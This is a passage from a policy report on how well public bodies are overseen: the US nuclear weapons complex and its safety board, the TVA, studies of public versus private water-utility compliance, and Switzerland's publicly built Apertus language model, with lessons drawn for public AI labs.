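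That can still be useful, because outside engineers notice assumptions that insiders have stopped questioning. In January 2024 the board found that Los Alamos had not analysed some possible accidents in moving radioactive material around the site, such as a vehicle going off a cliff. At a plutonium plant under construction at Savannah River in South Carolina, the board questioned a design that relied on workers noticing a spill or fire with their own senses and leaving before they received any radiation.

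The department can also reject the board's advice, as it did with a 2019 recommendation about accidents at Savannah River that could expose workers to tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in weapons. The board responded by requiring an annual report on improvements, and in April 2026 the department missed the deadline for that report. The board has also had management problems of its own. GAO says that independent reviews in 2018 blamed the board's declining effectiveness mainly on a "divisive and dysfunctional relationship" among its members, although the board has since carried out most of the recommended changes.

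### Rocky Flats and the contractor who could be prosecuted

On 6 June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a federal plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, to look for evidence of crimes. In 1992 the contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten environmental offences involving hazardous waste and water pollution, and paid an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors charged neither individuals nor the Energy Department, which owned the plant and supervised Rockwell. Members of the grand jury later protested publicly that they had wanted to indict people as well as the company.

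The law made a contractor much easier to punish than a federal agency. A year after the raid, the Congressional Research Service (1990) described the EPA as "largely confined to jawboning" at federal sites, meaning it could press other agencies to comply but not compel them. But it could enforce the law directly against the private companies that operated some of the sites. At Rocky Flats, a court could therefore hold the contractor responsible, but not the federal agency that owned the plant. If the government had run the plant with its own staff, prosecutors could have charged only individual employees.

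The contractor did not always bear the cost, though. Neighbours of Rocky Flats sued Rockwell and an earlier operator, Dow Chemical, in 1990 over plutonium contamination of their land. The companies settled for $375 million in 2016, and the government paid because it had promised to indemnify its contractors against nuclear claims. Congress also set up one compensation scheme in 1990 for uranium miners and people exposed to fallout from bomb tests, and another in 2000 for sick weapons workers. Neither covered people who had simply lived downwind of Hanford.

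### Fining the federal government

The Energy Department polluted water and mishandled hazardous waste at the uranium-processing plant it owned in Fernald, near Cincinnati. Ohio sought $250,000 in penalties for these past violations, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), but the department invoked sovereign immunity.

The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the department in April 1992, finding that Congress had not consented to state fines for past violations of either the water pollution law or the hazardous waste law. A judge could still order the department to comply and fine it for disobeying. But until someone obtained an order, the department could break these laws without risking a fine, whereas a private company could have been fined from the first day of a violation.

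Congress reversed the part of the ruling about hazardous waste within six months. The *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*, passed by the U.S. Congress, made federal sites subject to "all civil and administrative penalties and fines", whether the purpose was to punish a past violation or to end a continuing one. It altered four of the six answers, at least where hazardous waste was concerned:

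- **Inspection.** The EPA must inspect federal sites that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste, according to the EPA's *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table*.
- **Stopping.** The EPA can issue orders to a federal agency as it would to anyone else, although the agency may first confer with the EPA's head.
- **Redress.** States can sue the federal government and collect fines. The Act gave harmed individuals no new compensation.
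- **Payment.** Fines normally come out of the offending agency's own budget.

The last change came partly from President George H. W. Bush. An agency that disputed a fine in court might have been able to pay it from the government's standing fund for court judgments. Bush objected, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, that this would "put incentives in the wrong place" and remove the pressure on agencies to comply. He directed agencies to pay from their own appropriations unless the law required otherwise. Taxpayers would still supply the money, but the managers responsible would have less to spend on their programmes.

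The Act has large gaps. According to the EPA's copy of the legislative report, Congress exempted federal agencies, but not their employees, from criminal penalties under the waste laws, and it protected the employees from civil fines for official acts. Congress also delayed fines for three years for some storage of waste that is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, which the weapons plants had in abundance. And the Act did not give states general authority over nuclear safety, so a state can fine the Energy Department over a leaking drum of solvent but not over how it handles pure plutonium.

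Fines have nevertheless had some effect. In 2014 a drum burst in an underground waste store in New Mexico because workers at Los Alamos had packed it incorrectly. The state proposed about $54 million in penalties, and the department settled by agreeing to fund about $73 million in roads, water projects and other improvements. New Mexico's government did not run the laboratory or gain from its production, and unlike the safety board, it could make the department pay.

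This power may not last. Raw Story's *Whistleblower sounds alarm as Trump moves to silence nuclear watchdogs* (2026) reported a warning by New Mexico's top environmental official that the Trump administration could curtail the state's oversight of federal sites, especially Los Alamos. The federal government's consent to be fined rests on an ordinary law, which a later Congress could repeal.

### A board with one member

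The safety board has been much weaker since January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired and left it without the three members it needs for a quorum. Thomas Summers left in October 2025 at the end of his second term, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* reported that she was still the only member in July 2026.

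The staff can still inspect, and Summers delegated some powers before he left, including the power to require reports from the department. But without a quorum the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. The president and the Senate fill the seats, and board officials told GAO that they have no say over nominations or their timing. The last two appointments each took more than a year from nomination to confirmation. A president who finds the inspectors inconvenient can leave the board without a quorum simply by not nominating anyone.

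The Energy Department has also reduced what the safety board's remaining staff can see. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) had no denials of access to report to Congress. A year later the board (2026) listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". The department had excluded the board's staff from a regular safety call between headquarters and the sites, and had withheld schedules of hazardous experiments in Nevada. It also refused to provide the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

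Another dispute at Pantex stopped a safety review. The board's staff wanted to examine the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, since a stray current could be catastrophic, and asked for 33 documents. The department met with the staff twice, then paused cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction.

Several of the denials follow from a memorandum of 10 March 2026, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached to a letter of protest. In the memorandum, two senior officials told site managers that the board "is an advisory agency" and that the department keeps all decisions "as owner and operator". They told managers not to share draft safety standards and to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the board's authority.

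The board appears to have the better legal case. The law entitles it to whatever access "the Board considers necessary", and the secretary may refuse only individuals who lack a security clearance or do not need the access for their duties. When the department tried a similar restriction in 2018, Congress responded by strengthening the board's rights, including its access to internal deliberations. The department still has an argument, because Congress excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's functions, not every building at a weapons site is a nuclear facility, and officials may be more candid in private meetings. The memorandum also says that site managers had complained that board staff overreached. The board has no power to enforce its right of access, however, and must ask Congress to intervene again.

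In September 2026, a bipartisan committee of New Mexico's legislature voted unanimously to send protest letters to the president and the energy secretary (nuclear-news, *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls*, 2026). In late November, Neugeboren was still reporting on the restrictions in Nevada (*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026).

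### Who pays for the cleanup

Decades of weapons production contaminated soil, groundwater and buildings, and left tanks of radioactive waste. The Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts the Energy Department's cleanup liability at $538.6 billion on 30 September 2025, down from $544.5 billion a year earlier. That is almost $1,600 per American, more than one and a half times the yearly dividend that Senator Sanders's office promises from its AI fund.

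The true cost could be much higher. The estimate leaves out the cost of cleaning sites that no feasible method can clean, and some monitoring after 2100. *The Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), from the department's Office of Inspector General, reports that the department's auditors could not find enough evidence for parts of the estimate, including changes in the figures for Hanford. Tri-Cities Business News cites a department estimate of $364 billion to $589.4 billion for Hanford alone, with work continuing until 2086.

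The American Nuclear Society's *DOE nuclear cleanup costs, schedule delays continue to rise, GAO says* (2026) puts the cleanup office's budget at about $8.5 billion a year and the cost of the remaining work at its 15 sites at more than $500 billion. At that rate of spending, the work would take nearly 60 years, even if costs stopped rising. Most of the people paying for the cleanup were not born, or could not vote, when officials decided to postpone it.

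One advantage of public ownership here is that the federal government is still around to pay for the cleanup. A private company with a liability this large would have gone bankrupt and left the waste behind. At Rocky Flats, the government funded a cleanup that finished in 2005, and much of the site is now a wildlife refuge.

### The case for the laboratories

The people who built this system had security reasons for designing it this way. They started during the war, when they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and continued during an arms race with the Soviet Union, which had had spies at Los Alamos. Publishing Hanford's emissions would have helped foreign analysts estimate its plutonium output. Secrecy about bomb design was plainly justified, but it is harder to see why Hanford's neighbours could not learn about the 1949 release until decades after the Soviet Union had built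 its own arsenal.

The laboratories also did what elected leaders asked of them. Los Alamos produced a working bomb little more than two years after it opened. The wider network of national laboratories later built some of the world's fastest computers and helped start the Human Genome Project. These results are evidence that a public body can do research at the frontier. Contractor operation probably contributed to them, because universities could recruit scientists who would not have joined the civil service.

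Democratic institutions eventually corrected some of the abuses. Congress created the board, overturned much of the *Ohio* ruling and paid compensation to some victims. In the 1990s the Energy Department released many more secret records, and a presidential commission investigated radiation experiments on people. A private company would have had no duty to open its archives. But the reforms came only after the Cold War had begun to wane, when safety had become politically easier to pursue. The recent loss of access has coincided with a renewed increase in weapons production, which suggests that oversight may be weakest when the government most wants production.

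### How far the comparison with AI holds

A government AI laboratory that did military work would share several features of the weapons complex. Officials could classify the results of safety tests because a list of a model's dangerous abilities would help an enemy. Few people would have both the expertise and the security clearance to judge those results, and many of them would work for the laboratory or hope to. If a company such as OpenAI remained the contractor, its engineers would know far more about the model than the officials supervising them.

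The government shutdown of late 2025 showed how much the government can depend on its contractors. The Energy Department sent home most of the federal staff of its weapons agency while contractors continued nuclear operations, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board noted in an April 2026 letter. An AI laboratory could presumably also keep training a model after its public supervisors were sent home.

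The comparison is weaker in other respects. Most national laboratories do largely unclassified science, and an AI laboratory modelled on those would publish much of its work. The Atomic Energy Commission began with a legal monopoly, whereas a public AI laboratory would have private and foreign rivals whose models outsiders could compare with its own. If it offered its model to the public, millions of users would test it every day, which outsiders could not do with Hanford's reactors.

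AI is harder to control than nuclear material in some ways. Plutonium is scarce, heavy and detectable, and a neighbour with the right instrument can measure contamination without the owner's permission. A copy of a model fits on a few disks and emits nothing. Nuclear engineers also had agreed measures of radiation dose, while AI researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe. Outside inspectors would therefore need access to the model and to the laboratory's internal tests, the kind of access that the Energy Department has been withdrawing from the board.

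The department already has an AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to build a platform connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The order makes the energy secretary responsible for building and operating the platform, which must meet federal standards for classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. The secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, research results and partnerships with companies. The order does not create an independent safety inspector or require the secretary to report accidents to Congress. The existing safety board could not oversee the platform even with all five seats filled, because its authority covers only defence nuclear facilities.

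## Public power and water companies and their record of obeying safety rules

Schneier and Sanders want the computing that runs AI models to work like a public utility, with local or regional owners. Thousands of American cities, counties and other public bodies already own power and water companies, so their record gives some idea of what to expect. These companies are a fairer test of public ownership than the nuclear weapons plants, where the government regulated itself. A city's water company must meet the same federal limits on contaminants as a private one, and the EPA records violations by both.

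### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, improve farming and generate electricity in one of the poorest parts of the country. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted it to operate like a private company while keeping the power of the federal government, according to AllGov's *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)*. It now supplies about 10 million people in Tennessee and parts of six neighbouring states, mostly through local distributors. Since a 1959 law, its power business has funded itself by selling electricity, and Congress tends to leave self-funding corporations of this kind alone.

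The president nominates the nine part-time directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The board chooses the chief executive and sets electricity prices without the state commission review that a private company would face. Customers don't elect any of the directors. A family in Knoxville that objects to its electricity bill can vote for a president and two senators, but those officials are also responsible for many other issues.

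David Lilienthal, one of the first three directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), argued in *TVA: Democracy on the March* (1944) that the federal agency was democratic because it made its decisions in the Tennessee Valley and worked through local governments, colleges and farmers' groups. For example, farmers tried out TVA's fertilisers on their own land, with advice from county agents they already knew. Lilienthal called this grass-roots democracy and offered it as a remedy for remote government.

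The sociologist Philip Selznick studied TVA for about a year during the war and reached a less flattering conclusion in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). TVA had handed most of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, whose main ally, the American Farm Bureau Federation, represented better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation absorbs outsiders into its policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. TVA faced such threats from private power companies, which were fighting it in the courts and in Congress.

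The colleges defended TVA and gained influence over it in return. Selznick found that their allies inside TVA kept out other federal agencies that helped poor farmers, and weakened a policy of keeping the land around reservoirs publicly owned. Tenant farmers and Black farmers had little say. Local people took part in TVA's decisions, as Lilienthal claimed, but mainly those who already had an organisation to speak for them.

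Selznick studied TVA's farm programme, not its electricity business, and did not argue that TVA was bad for the valley. Cheap public power reached many farms that private companies had considered unprofitable. But a regional AI utility that invited the community to help run it could easily repeat the pattern. Universities, large employers and the heaviest users of computing could send staff to every meeting, while someone wrongly refused a loan by a model probably would not know about them.

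### The Tellico Dam and the Kingston ash spill

TVA began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 a zoologist found the snail darter, a small fish then unknown to science, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act a few months later. TVA kept building even after the government listed the fish as endangered, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ordered it to stop, although the dam was nearly finished.

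Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials who could exempt projects from the Act. The committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, partly because the dam's benefits did not justify even the cost of finishing it. Tennessee's representatives in Congress then attached an exemption to a spending bill, President Carter signed it in September 1979, and TVA closed the gates two months later. This was democratic accountability in one sense, since elected politicians made the final decision, but their decision exempted a public body from a law that private developers still had to obey.

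The Kingston spill was a more ordinary failure of management. On 22 December 2008, a dike collapsed at TVA's coal-fired power station in Kingston, Tennessee, and released about 5.4 million cubic yards of wet coal ash, which contains arsenic and other toxic metals. The ash covered about 300 acres and destroyed three houses. Nobody died in the collapse. TVA's inspector general reported in 2009 that warnings about the ash ponds went back more than 20 years, and that managers had never put the ponds under TVA's dam safety programme. At the time of the spill, no federal rule governed how power companies stored coal ash.

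People harmed by the spill could at least sue TVA, because the law that founded it allows lawsuits. A federal judge found TVA liable in 2012, and it later paid $27.8 million to settle the claims of more than 800 property owners. Workers who fell ill after the cleanup sued TVA's contractor, Jacobs Engineering, which argued that it shared the immunity TVA has as part of the government. The courts rejected that argument, and Jacobs settled in 2023, ten years after the first lawsuit. The cleanup cost about $1.2 billion. TVA's board decided to recover the money over 15 years from customers, who had not chosen the managers or caused the spill.

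TVA's nuclear plants had a much stronger outside regulator. In 1985, after a series of safety problems, TVA shut all five of its operating reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not let it restart them until it had made extensive repairs and management changes. The first reactor returned to service in 1988 and the last in 2007. An outside regulator can therefore keep a public utility's plants closed for years, at great expense, if the law gives it that power and other plants can supply the electricity.

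### Dismissing the directors

TVA's directors never had the protection from dismissal that the Supreme Court struck down in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and presidents have dismissed some of them. In August 2020, President Trump dismissed the chairman and another director over TVA's plan to replace some of its technology staff with contractors who employed foreign workers. In this case, an elected official openly forced a public corporation to abandon its plan within days.

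The 2025 dismissals were harder to connect to any particular decision. Trump removed Michelle Moore in late March and the chairman, Joe Ritch, a few days later. Tennessee's two senators had recently complained that the board was too slow to build new reactors. The removals left four directors, one short of a quorum, and in June Trump dismissed Beth Geer too. Managers could keep the power stations running with three directors, but the board could not adopt new policies without a quorum. It regained one only after the Senate confirmed four new directors in December.

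Bose (2026) reported in *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies* that four of Trump's nominees to the TVA board gave money to Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and other Republican politicians while the Senate was considering them. Political donations are legal, and these do not prove that anyone bought a seat. Still, senators are supposed to examine nominees on behalf of TVA's customers, who have no vote on them.

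In November 2026, the TVA board used its restored powers to make Mike Skaggs, the interim head since April, permanent chief executive (Everett, 2026, *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA*). But two directors were close to leaving, according to WIVK's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026). When Trump nominated a Chattanooga lawyer in early December, the Chattanooga Times Free Press still expected the board to lose its quorum again in January (*Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board*, 2026).

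Appalachian Voices' *Keep TVA affordable and accountable to the people* supports three bills in Congress intended to make the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) more transparent, whoever sits on its board. The bills would help customers see what the board was doing, but the president would still choose the directors.

### Whether government can regulate itself

Tennessee fined TVA $11.5 million for the Kingston spill. In 2014 a North Carolina power station owned by Duke Energy, a private company, spilled far less ash. Duke subsidiaries pleaded guilty to nine environmental crimes there and at other plants, and agreed to pay $102 million for fines and environmental projects. Political scientists have suspected for decades that regulators go easier on public bodies, but these two cases differ in too many ways to prove it.

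James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked in a 1977 essay, "Can the government regulate itself?" They doubted it, because an agency with friends in the legislature can often obtain an exemption easily. They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and that people who want stricter regulation might do better to leave daily management in private hands. Most later research consisted of case studies, many of them about the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA).

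Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), turned this suspicion into a theory they could test on thousands of facilities. They assume that private firms and public agencies both obey a rule when breaking it would leave them worse off. A filter costs both the same, but a public manager must also persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes to pay for it, while a private utility can usually recover the cost through a routine price review. Breaking the rule is also riskier for a private firm, which may lose customers or investors.

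Regulators have less reason to punish a public agency than a private company. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and nobody can realistically close a town's only water supplier. An agency may also persuade a court or legislature to overturn a penalty, and regulators may sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants. Konisky and Teodoro therefore predicted that public facilities would break more rules than similar private ones and receive fewer severe penalties.

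### What Konisky and Teodoro found

They tested the predictions on two federal laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. For air pollution, they used EPA records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Public bodies owned 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. For drinking water, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Public bodies owned 89 per cent of these utilities.

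Konisky and Teodoro used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding other measured factors constant. In every comparison, they controlled for earlier violations, differences between states and years, and the income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up of the surrounding county. For air, they also controlled for whether a facility was a major polluter and how often inspectors had visited. For water, they also controlled for the number of people served, the water source and a rough measure of the system's age.

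Public facilities did worse on all four measures of compliance:

| Measure | Average for all facilities | Estimated difference for public facilities | Difference as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking any air rule in a year | Just over 11% | 1 percentage point more | About 9% |
| Power plants and hospitals with high-priority air violations in a year | Just over 5% | 1 percentage point more | About 20% |
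| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | 0.02 more | 14% |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | 0.18 more | 29% |

The percentages in the last column are relative increases. The 20 per cent means that in a group of 100 public power plants and hospitals, about six rather than five would have high-priority violations in a given year. A public water utility would commit one extra health violation every 50 years or so, and one extra monitoring violation every five or six years. Some columns don't match exactly because of rounding. These differences matter across a country with thousands of utilities, but public ownership alone is a weak guide to whether a particular utility obeys the law.

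The evidence on penalties is weaker. Among power plants and hospitals that broke air rules, public ones were about five percentage points less likely to be fined than private ones, or 20 per cent less likely in relative terms, a statistically significant difference. But when Konisky and Teodoro counted all formal and informal sanctions, including warnings, the difference was about 1 per cent and could easily have been chance. Regulators were about three percentage points less likely to take formal action against public water utilities than against private ones. If ownership made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18 per cent of the time.

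Konisky and Teodoro count the water result as support anyway, because their data cover nearly every large utility in the country rather than a sample. That coverage removes the risk of an unusual sample, but chance still affects which violations occur and which officials handle them, so the result is only suggestive.

When Konisky and Teodoro widened the comparison to all the large air polluters that report to the EPA, including factories, public facilities still did slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group. That is plausible, since a city incinerator and an aluminium smelter have little in common, but it limits how far anyone can extend the findings to a new kind of facility such as a public AI data centre.

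Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, he said that selling public facilities could cause other problems, including a loss of accountability. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, suggested privatisation, but also subsidies to help agencies comply, stronger agency leadership and better incentives for regulators. If agencies break the rules because politicians won't pay for safety, a public utility with a guaranteed safety budget might comply as well as a private company.

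### Water studies that disagree

An earlier study, Wallsten and Kosec's *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (2008), found little overall difference between public and private ownership. It examined every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003, including those serving as few as 25 people. Among smaller systems, private owners had fewer violations of contaminant limits but more failures to test the water or report the results. The pattern was reversed among larger systems, especially those serving more than 100,000 people.

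Konisky and Teodoro answered in a footnote that Wallsten and Kosec's study did find differences between public and private systems, and that its results were "broadly consistent" with their own after allowing for the different methods. They are right that the study found differences. But Konisky and Teodoro found that public utilities did worse on both health and monitoring, while Wallsten and Kosec found that public systems, small or large, did worse on one and better on the other. Both studies may be accurate, since they cover different years and define health violations differently, but they don't support the same general claim about ownership.

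*Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow, 2020), a later study of more than two million violation records, also found a mixed pattern. Public systems had more health-related violations than private ones but fewer failures to monitor and report. Many private systems had missed a required test and never submitted the result, and the researchers suspected that some were avoiding bad results. Missing a test usually costs a system little, whereas exceeding a contaminant limit can mean paying for new pipes or treatment.

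A low count of contaminant violations is hard to interpret, because a water company can avoid finding contaminants by not testing for them. An AI utility would be similarly tempted to skip a safety test if failing it meant withdrawing a profitable service but missing it meant only a letter from the regulator. A public operator might also skip tests to spare a minister embarrassment.

The water industry has an interest in how people read these studies. Water Finance & Management's *New data suggests regulated water companies deliver higher quality water* reported on an analysis whose results favoured private systems. The analysis extended a 2018 study that linked private ownership with better compliance. The trade association for private water companies paid for the extended analysis but, as far as the article indicates, not for the original study.

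### Government facilities that respond to punishment

Research on wastewater contradicts part of Konisky and Teodoro's theory. Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson used monthly Clean Water Act records to study 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. They divided the government-owned facilities into 1,346 municipal sewage plants and 441 others, such as public hospitals and power plants, according to the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*.

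Earnhart and Jacobson found that the municipal sewage plants exceeded their permitted pollution limits more often than the private facilities did, but were better at reporting. The other government facilities had fewer pollution violations than the private ones, although Earnhart and Jacobson compared these government facilities with private facilities of many kinds. Konisky and Teodoro found the opposite for air pollution at public hospitals and power plants, which had more violations than private ones.

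Regulators took action against municipal sewage plants more often than against private facilities, but against other government facilities less often, so they did not consistently go easier on government. Earnhart and Jacobson found that government facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while private facilities showed no significant improvement. This suggests that penalties matter to public managers, though it doesn't prove that private managers ignore them. A fine that barely affects a city's budget may still embarrass the mayor or help a manager persuade the council to pay for repairs.

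However, regulators can take a long time to act. In September 2023 the Justice Department (2023) sued the wastewater authority of Hamilton County, Tennessee, over repeated sewage spills, seeking penalties and a court order. An outside body could therefore take this public utility to court, but it did so more than twelve years after the earliest spills in the complaint, which dated from July 2011.

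### Nuclear reactors that changed owners

Comparing the same facility before and after a sale avoids some of the problems of comparing different facilities. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, did this for American nuclear reactors. From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. Hausman compared changes in safety at those reactors with changes over the same period at unsold reactors.

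Hausman found that the sold reactors had become, if anything, safer. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity. In her 2014 account of the research, she suggests that the new owners had a strong reason to prevent accidents, because a closed reactor earned them nothing. The old utilities could charge customers enough to cover their costs even when a reactor performed badly.

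The reactor sales mainly changed how the owners earned money, so they don't show that private ownership works better than public ownership. Most of the sellers were already private companies whose prices the states regulated, although the New York Power Authority, a state body, sold two reactors in 2000. An AI utility that could pass all its costs on to users might have the same weak incentive to prevent breakdowns, whether a city or a private company owned it.

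The size of the improvement is also in doubt. Lei and Tsai (*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, 2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman had acknowledged that her estimates were imprecise because accidents are rare, and that nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. She also thought the improvement depended on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants.

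### Why ownership may not be the cause

Governments and companies don't acquire utilities at random, so some of the difference between public and private facilities may come from the facilities themselves. For example, most private water systems are tiny, and many serve a single mobile home park or apartment complex. Wallsten and Kosec found slightly more contaminant violations in private systems than in those owned by local governments, but fewer once they adjusted for size, location, water source and local income.

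Water quality also depends on money. *Water Works*, a study of 266 million water readings, found more pollution in low-income areas, and less after water systems received federal loans. A poor city may have old pipes because its residents cannot afford new ones, and private companies may not want to buy its water system. Konisky and Teodoro accounted for county income and poverty but had no measure of each utility's finances, and a single county can contain both a rich suburb and a bankrupt city.

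Public bodies also often serve the places and people that private firms avoid. A public hospital may have to treat patients who can't pay, which leaves less money for new boilers. A city sewage plant must accept whatever comes down the drains, including a surge of rainwater after a storm, while a factory can change its process or reduce production. Earnhart and Jacobson concluded that forces beyond managers' control contributed to the municipal plants' violations. Konisky and Teodoro's study of air pollution did not list the age of a power plant or the fuel it burned among its controls. If public owners had more old coal plants, violations attributed to public ownership could have been due to the plants' age and fuel.

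The ownership records in the EPA's drinking water database are unreliable. GAO found that the EPA does not define ownership types for the states or check what they enter. Random mistakes would tend to hide any real difference in compliance between public and private systems. If states misclassified badly run systems more often than others, the errors could also create a false difference.

Studies of sales can avoid some of these problems, because a town's geography and water source stay the same when its water company changes hands. Sorensen Montoya followed municipal systems that private companies had bought in four states, compared them with similar systems, and found fewer violations and lower levels of contaminants after the sales. This is probably the best evidence here in favour of private ownership. But cities may sell after putting off repairs for years, and a buyer with money to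 invest could then make improvements that a well-funded city would also have made. The result is weak evidence about cities that chose to keep their systems.

Public control can also be weak where voters directly elect the people in charge. Bodere, Brancaccio and Kang, who studied water systems in California, note that elections for the local officials who run them often have only one candidate, and that incumbents win most contested races. Residents cannot vote out an official who runs unopposed. The researchers also argue that a shortage of money does not fully explain why water systems invest too little.

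Taken together, the studies do not show that public ownership by itself makes utilities better at obeying safety rules. They suggest that many public water systems exceed contaminant limits somewhat more often than comparable private ones, but the difference depends on the system's size and may partly reflect poverty or old equipment. The studies cannot show how a public AI utility would behave. The EPA can count violations because it has set legal limits for substances such as arsenic, but governments have not yet agreed on comparable limits for what an AI model may do.

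Wallsten and Kosec found that water systems had fewer violations of both kinds in counties where customers were spread among more suppliers, a more consistent pattern than the effect of ownership. Residents could not switch suppliers, but they and the regulators could compare their supplier with its neighbours, and a manager could not easily blame the local geology when the next town's water was clean. Such counties may differ in other ways, so the comparison might not be the cause of the lower violations. Even so, it would cost little to require regional AI utilities to run the same safety tests and publish the results, whereas a single national utility would give the public nothing to compare.

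## Apertus, a language model built by Swiss public institutions

Switzerland has built a publicly owned AI model, which offers more direct evidence of how such systems behave than utilities can. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, trained the language model, called Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it on 2 September 2025. The name is Latin for "open", and the institutions published almost everything that went into the model. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) calls it the most advanced public AI model in the world. It is far weaker than the best private models, which limits the damage a mistake could do.

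### What the institutions published

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained both on text in more than 1,800 languages, as they describe in *Apertus v1 Technical Report*. Anyone may download the weights, alter them and use them commercially. The team also released the training code, intermediate versions of the model, a full account of the training data, and a charter of principles the model should follow. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek publish weights but not training data. The OSAI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, lists the first Apertus model's training data as released and documented.

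CSCS (2026) announced an update, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July 2026. It can interpret images and audio, and has an optional mode for reasoning before it answers. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update beat its predecessor on nearly every benchmark.

Apertus does have some of the benefits that advocates expect from public ownership. The team left out web pages whose owners had told AI companies not to collect them, including older copies of those pages. This removed 8 per cent of the English data and 4 per cent of the rest. Sanders and Schneier know of no other developer that goes so far, but they point out that the team does not pay the writers whose work it uses.

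The team could also serve people whom companies tend to neglect. Fewer than one in a hundred Swiss residents speak Romansh, the country's fourth national language. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual speakers to rate translations from German into one variety of Romansh without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model scored 77 out of 100, while EuroLLM, a European model almost three times its size, scored less than 4. The raters came from the team and its professional network, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

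### Who pays and who decides

Swiss taxpayers cover most of the cost. CSCS, which belongs to ETH Zurich, granted the project time on its Alps supercomputer, and the universities employ the researchers. Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing for the first model would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices. About 20 researchers spent much of six months on the model, and some 80 others helped. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the state, is a strategic partner, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* home page. The initiative, the wider research programme to which Apertus belongs, also invites other companies to fund research.

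The chain of delegation from Swiss voters to the engineers is long. Voters elect a parliament, parliament elects the seven-member government, and the government appoints the presidents of the two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich. Below the presidents, professors largely run their own research, a freedom the constitution protects. Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich lead Apertus.

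EPFL's *Apertus* announcement describes Jaggi as a member of the Swiss AI Initiative's steering committee, so a person who helps steer the programme also leads its best-known project. It is not yet established who the other members are or whether they can refuse a release. Xu and colleagues explain that the head of safety and security makes a recommendation "to inform a release/no-release decision", but their account of the process does not identify who makes the final decision.

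The distance from politicians is deliberate. Sanders and Schneier, who interviewed Schlag, write that the scientists do not want to be obliged to take political input or give up authority over their project. Sanders and Schneier conclude that Apertus lacks the public oversight that people expect of a water or electricity company. There is a good argument for the distance. Swiss residents vote on national questions several times a year, and a minister who controlled the model could tilt its answers before a vote. Parliament could still ask the universities to explain a bad release, but only afterwards.

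### The Swiss AI Charter

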